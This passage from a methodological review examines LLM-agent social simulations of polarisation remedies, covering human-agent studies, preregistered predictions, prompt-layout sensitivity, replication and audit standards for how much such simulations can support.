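The method is also awkward for a simulated network because agents have to write posts in character. And an LLM told that it is in a test of a remedy for polarisation may produce the result such tests usually report. One compromise is to tell the agents that the posts in the feed were chosen at random, but not what the researchers hope to find.

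### Putting people among the agents

Another approach is to populate the platform with agents and study how real people react. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) recruited 122 people to use a copy of X for ten minutes. Each person was the only human on the platform, alongside 30 agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini and had already discussed universal basic income among themselves.

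In the polarised version of the discussion, agents took extreme positions in emotional and confident language, while in the moderate version they admitted uncertainty and engaged constructively with the other side. The researchers also varied the share of recommended posts that favoured a basic income (30%, 50% or 70%). Participants answered questions before and after, on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Polarised discussion | Moderate discussion |
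|---|---|---|
| How polarised the debate seemed | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| How emotional it seemed | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| How much uncertainty people expressed | 2.07 | 2.90 |
| Comments written per participant | 0.28 | 0.77 |

These differences in perception are large, but they mainly confirm that participants noticed what the researchers had told the agents to do. The drop in comments is more informative because nothing in the design required it. Participants' own opinions about a basic income did not change significantly in either version. The largest shift, 0.41 points against it, occurred in the polarised discussion with mostly critical posts.

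With about 60 people in each version of the discussion, the study could reliably detect only differences in opinion change of about 0.22 points (half a standard deviation) or more. The effects in the large feed trials were less than a tenth of that, so the result is compatible with no influence and also with an influence much larger than any of those trials found.

Using real participants removes the need to assume how people update their beliefs, which is where LLM agents perform worst. It also avoids Gui and Toubia's problem on the human side, since a participant remains the same person whatever the feed contains. But it does not make the surroundings realistic, because an LLM still wrote every post, with the resulting faults of tone and vocabulary.

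The agents in this study also stopped posting before the participant arrived. Everyone therefore saw the same starting material, but nobody answered the participant's comments, and the participant could not influence anyone. Letting the agents reply would restore the exchanges that make real arguments heated, but it would also make participants' experiences differ and harder to compare. Ten minutes with instructions to "form an opinion on the topic" is also very different from months of casual scrolling.

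### Publishing the prediction first

In all the comparisons so far, the human result came first, which weakens them. A researcher who knows the result can adjust prompts, doses or measures until the simulation agrees, often without noticing. Two of the researchers behind the news simulation had also worked on the YouTube experiment they compared it with. The LLM's training data may also include the result, as with Facebook's message to voters.

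Li and colleagues suggest a stronger test: using the simulation to make predictions, then running the experiment on people. To make the test blind, the researchers would fix the model version, prompts and code, and publish a predicted effect for each remedy before the human trial begins. They should include some remedies they expect to fail, because if every remedy tested works, a simulation that always predicts success will be right every time.

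The simulation also has to copy the trial as it will run. A browser extension changes the feeds of a few thousand people on a platform that otherwise stays the same, whereas most simulated remedies apply to everyone. In LLM-SocioPol, for example, the message with friends raised turnout by 5.6 points when researchers compared a fully treated network with an untreated one, but by only 3.9 points when they compared treated and untreated agents in the same network.

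Scoring needs a simple rival, and the natural one is a prediction that nothing works:

Skill = 1 − Σ (predicted effect − observed effect)² / Σ (observed effect)²

Both sums run over all the remedies. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting no effect, and a negative skill is worse. Suppose three remedies change polarisation by −0.04, −0.03 and 0 standard deviations, and a simulation had predicted −0.20, −0.10 and −0.02. The predicted order is correct, but the skill is about −11, so assuming that no remedy works would have given far more accurate effect sizes.

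If earlier trials had shown that the simulation exaggerates fivefold, the researchers could have divided every prediction by five in advance, and the skill would have been about 0.95. But one correction may not suit every remedy. The simulated effect was ten times too large for Facebook's message and, at a similar dose, somewhat too small for news on YouTube. A correction for reranking will probably have to come from other reranking trials.

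Experiments on people are expensive because the effects are small and detecting them takes many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.027 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 21,500 people in each. Surveying everyone beforehand reduces this to about 4,100 per group if people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.9. Simulated trials need similarly large samples if agents respond as weakly as people do. Larooij and Törnberg's five runs of 500 agents give 2,500 per version, so a realistic effect on individual agents' feelings could easily go unnoticed.

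Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to run such a trial. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Platform Field Experiments* how outsiders can change recommendations, moderation or the app itself on open networks such as Bluesky. An independent team could offer a custom feed there, randomly assign the feed's users to different rankings, and compare the results with predictions it had already published. Bluesky's users are not typical of the public, so the simulated population would have to represent them rather than Americans in general.

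The trial should record each step between the feed and the final attitude: what people saw, what they engaged with, whom they followed and how they felt about the other side. Simulations already produce most of these records, so researchers could compare the two at each step. Otherwise, they could miss errors that cancel out. For example, if simulated agents engage too much with opposing posts but learn too little from them, the simulation could predict the right change in polarisation for one remedy and the wrong change for the next.

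## Whether results survive another set-up, and what claims they can carry

Experiments on people are the best test of a simulated remedy, but almost none allow a direct comparison on polarisation. Researchers can run a cheaper check at any time by changing a detail that should make no difference, such as whether a profile is written as a bullet list, and rerunning the simulation. If the finding disappears, it is not worth testing on people. A finding that survives many such changes is robust, but it may still be wrong, because a simulation can give the same wrong answer every time.

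### One profile in three layouts

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues tested how much such details can matter, beginning with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players choose in each of ten rounds whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Every agent had the profile of a strategic player who tries to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this profile as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

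When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout hardly matters. However, in the same team's October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, DeepSeek agents cooperated 7.7 points less often with the table than with the paragraph.

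Differences in wording between the three profiles can't explain most of the gap in cooperation. The list ends with a separate instruction to "Stay strategic and competitive", whereas the paragraph mentions staying competitive only in passing. But the table contains the same instruction and nearly the same wording as the list, and GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 97% of the time with the table and 23% with the list.

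Testing one agent at a time would not have shown the problem correctly. The researchers also had each agent play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. The table shows how much GPT-5.2's level of cooperation differed from its level with the paragraph.

| Layout | Average gap against simple programs | Gap when two agents play each other |
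|---|---|---|
| Bullet list | 27 points | 75 points |
| Table | 59 points | 1 point |

A builder who had tested only single agents would have chosen the list over the table. Interaction can magnify a small difference between agents or cancel a large one, so robustness checks have to run the whole simulation.

### Social conditions and mere presentation

Ye and colleagues also simulated an echo chamber, in which 100 agents argued over 15 rounds about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. The network was fixed and the agents' stances did not change, so the results concern only who reposts and replies to whom. The researchers measured the share of these interactions that were between agents in the same stance group. They also measured the interactions' assortativity, calculated here from stance groups rather than exact stances. The table shows results for GPT-5.2.

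| What changed | Assortativity | Interactions within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily of the starting network: low, medium, high | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 | 46.2%, 54.2%, 53.8% |
| Feed of 10 posts instead of 5 | 0.247 to 0.277 | 54.2% to 56.8% |
| Memory of 4 rounds instead of 2 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Chance of being active each round: 0.5 instead of 0.3 | No significant change | No significant change |

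Ye and colleagues also varied which side occupied the network's hubs. This did not significantly affect assortativity, but 75.9% of interactions stayed within groups when supporters of regulation held the hubs, compared with 69.0% when opponents did. The share was also within this range when hubs were assigned randomly. However, it was 54.2% in the table's medium network, which had similar homophily and the same distribution of ties. They don't explain this difference, which is larger than any effect in the table.

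Real networks differ in how strongly like-minded people cluster, so a simulation can reasonably be sensitive to homophily, and that sensitivity indicates which platforms a finding might apply to. Sensitivity to the layout of a profile gives no such guidance, because layout corresponds to nothing in real users. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, when the echo-chamber profiles were rewritten from bullets to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but often directed it at someone else. Assortativity fell by 0.194, more than the 0.145 difference between low and high homophily in the earlier study. With the other three models it fell by at most 0.035.

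Some choices are hard to classify as either technical or socially meaningful. Ye and colleagues treat feed size and activity as technical details, but real platforms decide how many posts to show, and real users differ in how often they log in. Researchers need to classify these choices before the first run, because otherwise they could call an inconvenient result socially meaningful after seeing it.

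The sensitivity results also changed. In the October study, with the same model and listed values, a longer feed had almost no effect on assortativity (+0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.018 to +0.021), while more frequent activity raised it by 0.068. A longer memory still made no difference with GPT-5.2 but raised assortativity with the other three models. The two studies used different statistical tests, but that can't explain why the estimated effect of feed size fell from 0.030 in May to 0.001 in October. The May result may have been a false positive, since the researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons. One audit on one model is not enough to show that a setting doesn't affect the results.

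### Repeating an echo-chamber study

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the echo-chamber simulation by Wang and colleagues. Their framework, EASE, separates a simulation into its environment, agents, engine and evaluation, so researchers can replace one part and keep the rest. They ran the agents on GPT-4o-mini and averaged five runs. The table compares the changes over a run.

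| Network | Variance of opinions: original, repeat | Disagreement between neighbours: original, repeat | Correlation between neighbours: original, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | +0.584, +0.520 | −0.185, +0.023 | +0.400, +0.296 |
| Scale-free | +0.584, +0.590 | −0.471, −0.362 | +0.670, +0.579 |
| Random | +0.936, +0.460 | +0.164, +0.048 | +0.486, +0.353 |

In the repeat, opinions again spread out on every network while neighbours' opinions became more closely correlated. But the random network, which had the largest rise in variance in the original study, had the smallest in the repeat, and disagreement between neighbours no longer fell on the small-world network. The repeat therefore supports the claim that these agents form echo chambers, but not the claim that random networks polarise them most.

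Sarangi and colleagues also ran the original code and again got different numbers but similar trends. They suggest that randomness and changes to the commercial model could explain the differences. If so, publishing code is not enough to make a simulation repeatable, because the company that provides the model can alter it at any time.

They then moved the scale-free simulation to a platform where agents could post, reply, repost and like, and changed the agents in several ways. Every version started with a variance of 2.13.

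| Model | Memory | Reminder of own previous opinion | Final variance | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Original | Yes | 2.99 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Original | No | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simpler | Yes | 2.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simpler | No | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Original | Yes | 2.61 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Simpler | No | 2.30 | 0.03 |

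Variance rose in every version, by between 0.17 and 0.86. The direction of the change looks robust, but its size depends heavily on how the agents remember and which model they use. With Qwen and the original memory, neighbours ended up disagreeing more than at the start, whereas with GPT-4o-mini they ended up disagreeing less.

Sarangi and colleagues also tested a remedy in the version without the social platform, by showing agents neighbours with opposing opinions instead of similar ones. Final variance fell from 2.72 to 1.80, which supports Wang and colleagues' finding that opposing views moderate these agents. Wang and colleagues had also found that their nudges made neighbours less alike, but in this test the correlation between neighbours did not fall (0.38 with similar opinions and 0.41 with opposing ones).

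### When the set-up hides an effect

Most of these checks test whether the level of polarisation changes. A trial of a remedy measures the difference between two versions of a platform, and this difference can persist even if the levels change. Suppose that rewriting the profiles raises the E-I index from −0.84 to −0.60 in the baseline and from −0.74 to −0.50 under bridging. The network looks much less segregated, but the effect of bridging is still 0.10. Researchers therefore need to rerun both versions in each new set-up.

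Sarangi and colleagues did this for feeds and engagement. They compared a chronological feed with a recommender based on Twitter data, using Qwen3.5-4B agents that saw ten posts per session. The table shows the average number of actions per session over ten runs.

| Set-up | Newest posts first | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 actions | 11.21 | 11.41 |
| At most 20 actions | 15.60 | 16.91 |
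| At most 20, with a strict instruction to act realistically | 10.08 | 10.70 |
| The same, with reasoning before each action | 2.11 | 2.14 |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. With a limit of 12, agents used nearly all their actions under either feed, so the recommender had little room to increase activity. When agents reasoned first, they acted about twice per session, which is far more plausible for ten posts. However, the recommender's effect disappeared. A larger Qwen model restored the effect under the strict instruction (12.95 against 16.24) but not when agents reasoned first.

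A study using any one of these set-ups could have reported a clear answer about recommenders. The last set-up has the most realistic amount of activity, but that doesn't show that its agents respond to different feeds as people would.

### Counting runs rather than agents

Treating every agent as a separate piece of evidence also creates false confidence. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of one model the same instructions, apart from a private briefing that favoured one of two sides. The copies discussed a budget in pairs for 30 rounds. They answered an unrelated ten-question personality test before and after the discussions.

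Copies that had talked changed their answers more than copies that had the same briefings but had not talked. The extra change, summed over five personality traits, was 0.917 points in one budget scenario and 0.912 in the other, or about 0.18 points per trait. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is a single observation.

Their experiment supports this conclusion less directly than the paper's title suggests. A control group that wrote as much text without any partners changed its answers about three quarters as much as the social agents did, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Eight agents could also each change in their own way without depending on one another. The direct measure of dependence is how much more alike agents in the same run are than agents in different runs. This correlation ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, so some sets of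 runs showed no sign of dependence.

The stronger argument comes from the design of a trial. Agents in one run read and answer one another, so an odd post early on can affect many of them. The researcher also applies the remedy to the whole platform, not to each agent separately. If ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run, a standard formula gives the number of independent observations that they are worth:

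Effective observations = (runs × agents per run) / [1 + (agents per run − 1) × ρ]

For example, if 500 agents are split into five runs of 100 and the correlation is 0.129, the highest that Zheng and colleagues found, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.129, or about 13.8. The 500 agents are then equivalent to about 36 independent observations. Increasing each run to 500 agents raises the total to 2,500 agents but gives only about 38 independent observations, and adding more agents to the five runs cannot raise that number above 39. Splitting the original 500 agents into ten runs of 50 gives about 68.

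These figures are only illustrative, because the correlation comes from groups of eight, and distant agents in a large network may be less alike. But even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce 500 agents across five runs to about 250 independent observations. For a measure of the whole network, such as the E-I index, each run produces one value, so five runs give five observations.

Zheng and colleagues compare runs with an exact permutation test. The test lists every way of dividing the results into two groups of the same sizes, and the p-value is the share of these that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. With three runs per version there are 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10 and the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect. With five runs per version there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value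 is about 0.008.

Thirty runs on GPT-5.2 give a precise estimate of how its agents behave with one prompt. However many runs are added, the confidence interval does not account for how results would differ with another model or prompt.

### Matching the claim to the checks

Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should need broader checks. They distinguish three kinds of claim, shown here with bridging as the example.

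| Kind of claim | Example | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Bridging may reduce segregation, so it deserves a trial | The result doesn't depend on one prompt, run or model |
| Mechanism | Bridging reduces segregation by introducing users to reasonable opponents | Also vary profiles, memory, interaction rules, network and measures |
| Policy | Platforms should adopt bridging to reduce segregation | The broadest and most precise checks |

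Higher stakes also call for more checks, as do simulations that leave agents more freedom. To make such checks comparable, Ye and colleagues offer an audit card with five steps. Applied to "bridging ranking reduces segregation", using the platform by Larooij and Törnberg, it might look like this:

1. **State the claim.** Ranking strangers' posts by empathy and reasoning raises the E-I index compared with ranking them by popularity. To count as preserved, the rise must be at least 0.05, which is 2.5 percentage points in the share of ties across parties.

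2. **Classify the choices.** The proportion of moderates is a social condition. The choice of LLM and the layout of profiles are technical. Sentences such as "You hate the Democratic Party" are harder to classify. How much people care about politics is a social condition, but the rule that turns a survey rating of 10 into "hate" is not.

3. **Fix the tests in advance.** Run both feeds in the original set-up and after each of five changes: two other LLMs, another layout, profiles without the loves and hates, and more moderates. Use ten runs of each.

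4. **Report the sensitivity.** Give the difference between the feeds in every set-up, with its uncertainty calculated across runs.

5. **Limit the claim.** Choose one of four verdicts.

| What the tests find | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A rise of at least 0.05 in every set-up, with enough precision | Robust, within the conditions tested |
| The rise occurs only with more moderates | Scope-limited |
| The rise disappears when the profile has another layout | Implementation-sensitive |
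| Too few tests, or results too uncertain | Inconclusive |

The existing evidence on bridging is inconclusive. Larooij and Törnberg used one model and five runs per version, and chance could plausibly explain the improvement under bridging. Michailidis and colleagues later found that partisan sentences in the agents' profiles greatly affected segregation on this platform, but they did not repeat the bridging test. Removing those sentences could increase the effect of bridging, because agents would be more willing to follow opponents, or reduce it, because the baseline would already be more mixed.

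The threshold in the first step is easy to neglect. In May, Ye and colleagues judged their own claim that an echo chamber existed to be scope-limited, because the share of interactions within groups passed 50% only with medium or high homophily. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, they later called the same kind of claim inconclusive, because they had not set a criterion for what counts as an echo chamber. The later verdict is better, because 50% is an arbitrary threshold. The agents belonged to three groups, and if both measures use the same groups, they imply that about 37% of interactions would stay within a group by chance, so even the network at 46.2% was more segregated than chance.

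### Sensitivity and cost

Critics of such audits can argue that every empirical method is sensitive to how it is set up, so it would be unfair to hold LLM simulations to a standard that no other method meets. Survey results depend on the wording of questions, older agent-based models on their starting values, and statistical results on which variables the analyst includes.

Ye and colleagues accept the premise but reply that other fields have ways to deal with it. In a multiverse analysis, for example, social scientists repeat an analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and report the full range of results. LLM simulations need an equivalent because any sentence in a prompt can affect the results, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. This reply is convincing, although someone still has to judge which choices are reasonable.

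The amount of computation required is a more serious objection. The bridging audit above needs ten runs of each of two feeds in six set-ups, or 120 runs. At 10,000 steps per run, agents would take 1.2 million turns, compared with 350,000 in the original trial of all six remedies. Testing every combination of three models, two layouts, two kinds of profile and two populations would take 480 runs.

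Ye and colleagues suggest testing the choices most likely to affect the claim and publishing a list of the rest so that other teams can test them. Exploratory claims would need far fewer runs. This makes audits feasible, but changing one choice at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. In the simulations by Sarangi and colleagues, Qwen agents that received reminders changed their opinions almost four times as much per step with the original memory as with the simpler one. GPT-4o-mini agents changed slightly less with the original memory, so testing memory on only one model would have given the wrong impression of the other.

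### What simulations may be used for

Researchers also disagree about whether any audit could make simulations good enough for decisions about real platforms. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the method's problems are tractable. The best argument for this view is that researchers can measure many of the faults and have already reduced some. For example, interviews and additional training made the agents built by Park and colleagues more accurate, and fine-tuning made those in *DEBATE* less quick to agree. A cheap, repeatable method that is improving can also be useful before it is perfect. So far, however, the clearest improvements are in survey answers and short discussions, which don't establish that agents predict how a population would respond to a new feed.

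A stricter position is that simulations should only be used to generate hypotheses. Ye and colleagues present the objection that LLM agents are not human, so their behaviour isn't evidence about people, however robust the results are. This objection is stronger when models share the same faults, as they did in the persuasion study by Chen and colleagues, because a result that holds across six models may then reflect something they all learned in training.

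Ye and colleagues reply that claims which survive an audit deserve more weight than those that don't, even if they remain weaker than evidence from people. This is right, but while failing an audit is a good reason to reject a claim, passing one removes only some of the reasons to doubt it. They add that researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies, so those studies need the strongest audits. This explains why audits are urgent, but not why using simulations in this way is justified.

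The stricter position better fits the current evidence on remedies for polarisation, because researchers have not yet shown that simulations can predict how these remedies affect people. Simulations are still valuable for generating hypotheses. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project in which a university's emergency planners worked with simulated evacuations. The planners doubted the predictions, but mistakes in the simulations reminded them of practical concerns, such as wheelchair ramps. Similarly, if a bridging score rewarded bland posts in a simulated feed, a platform's designers could check for this in a real trial.

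Calling a simulation exploratory should not excuse it from scrutiny. Zhao and colleagues cite the philosopher Eckhart Arnold, who criticised more than thirty years of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma simulations for producing almost no successful empirical applications. When challenged, modellers often fell back on calling their work merely exploratory, without specifying its limits. An exploratory study of bridging can avoid this by stating the hypothesis it has produced and what result in human participants would refute it.

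Zhao and colleagues argue instead that a simulation should contain a plausible mechanism before anyone uses it to predict the effects of an untried change. They draw a comparison with a barometer, whose reading helps to forecast the weather but doesn't cause it, so forcing the needle to "fair" won't stop the rain. Matching today's segregated networks is likewise not enough if agents choose whom to follow for different reasons than people do.

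Bridging is thought to work because people who see reasonable posts from opponents become more willing to follow them. Researchers could test this by showing people and agents the same accounts, varying the party label and the tone of the posts separately. If people respond to tone while agents respond almost entirely to the label, the simulation will underestimate the effect of bridging even if its baseline network looks right.

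The upper levels of Zhao and colleagues' scale require a hypothesis and evidence, but not a full account of the mechanism, which nobody can yet give for most of an LLM's choices. Zhao and colleagues also accept that a model can be useful for prediction without a known mechanism if researchers can check its outputs against observed results. A simulation that had correctly predicted how several rerankings affected people could therefore be a reasonable guide to a similar reranking, but it would give much less support to predictions about a very different change, such as abolishing follower counts.
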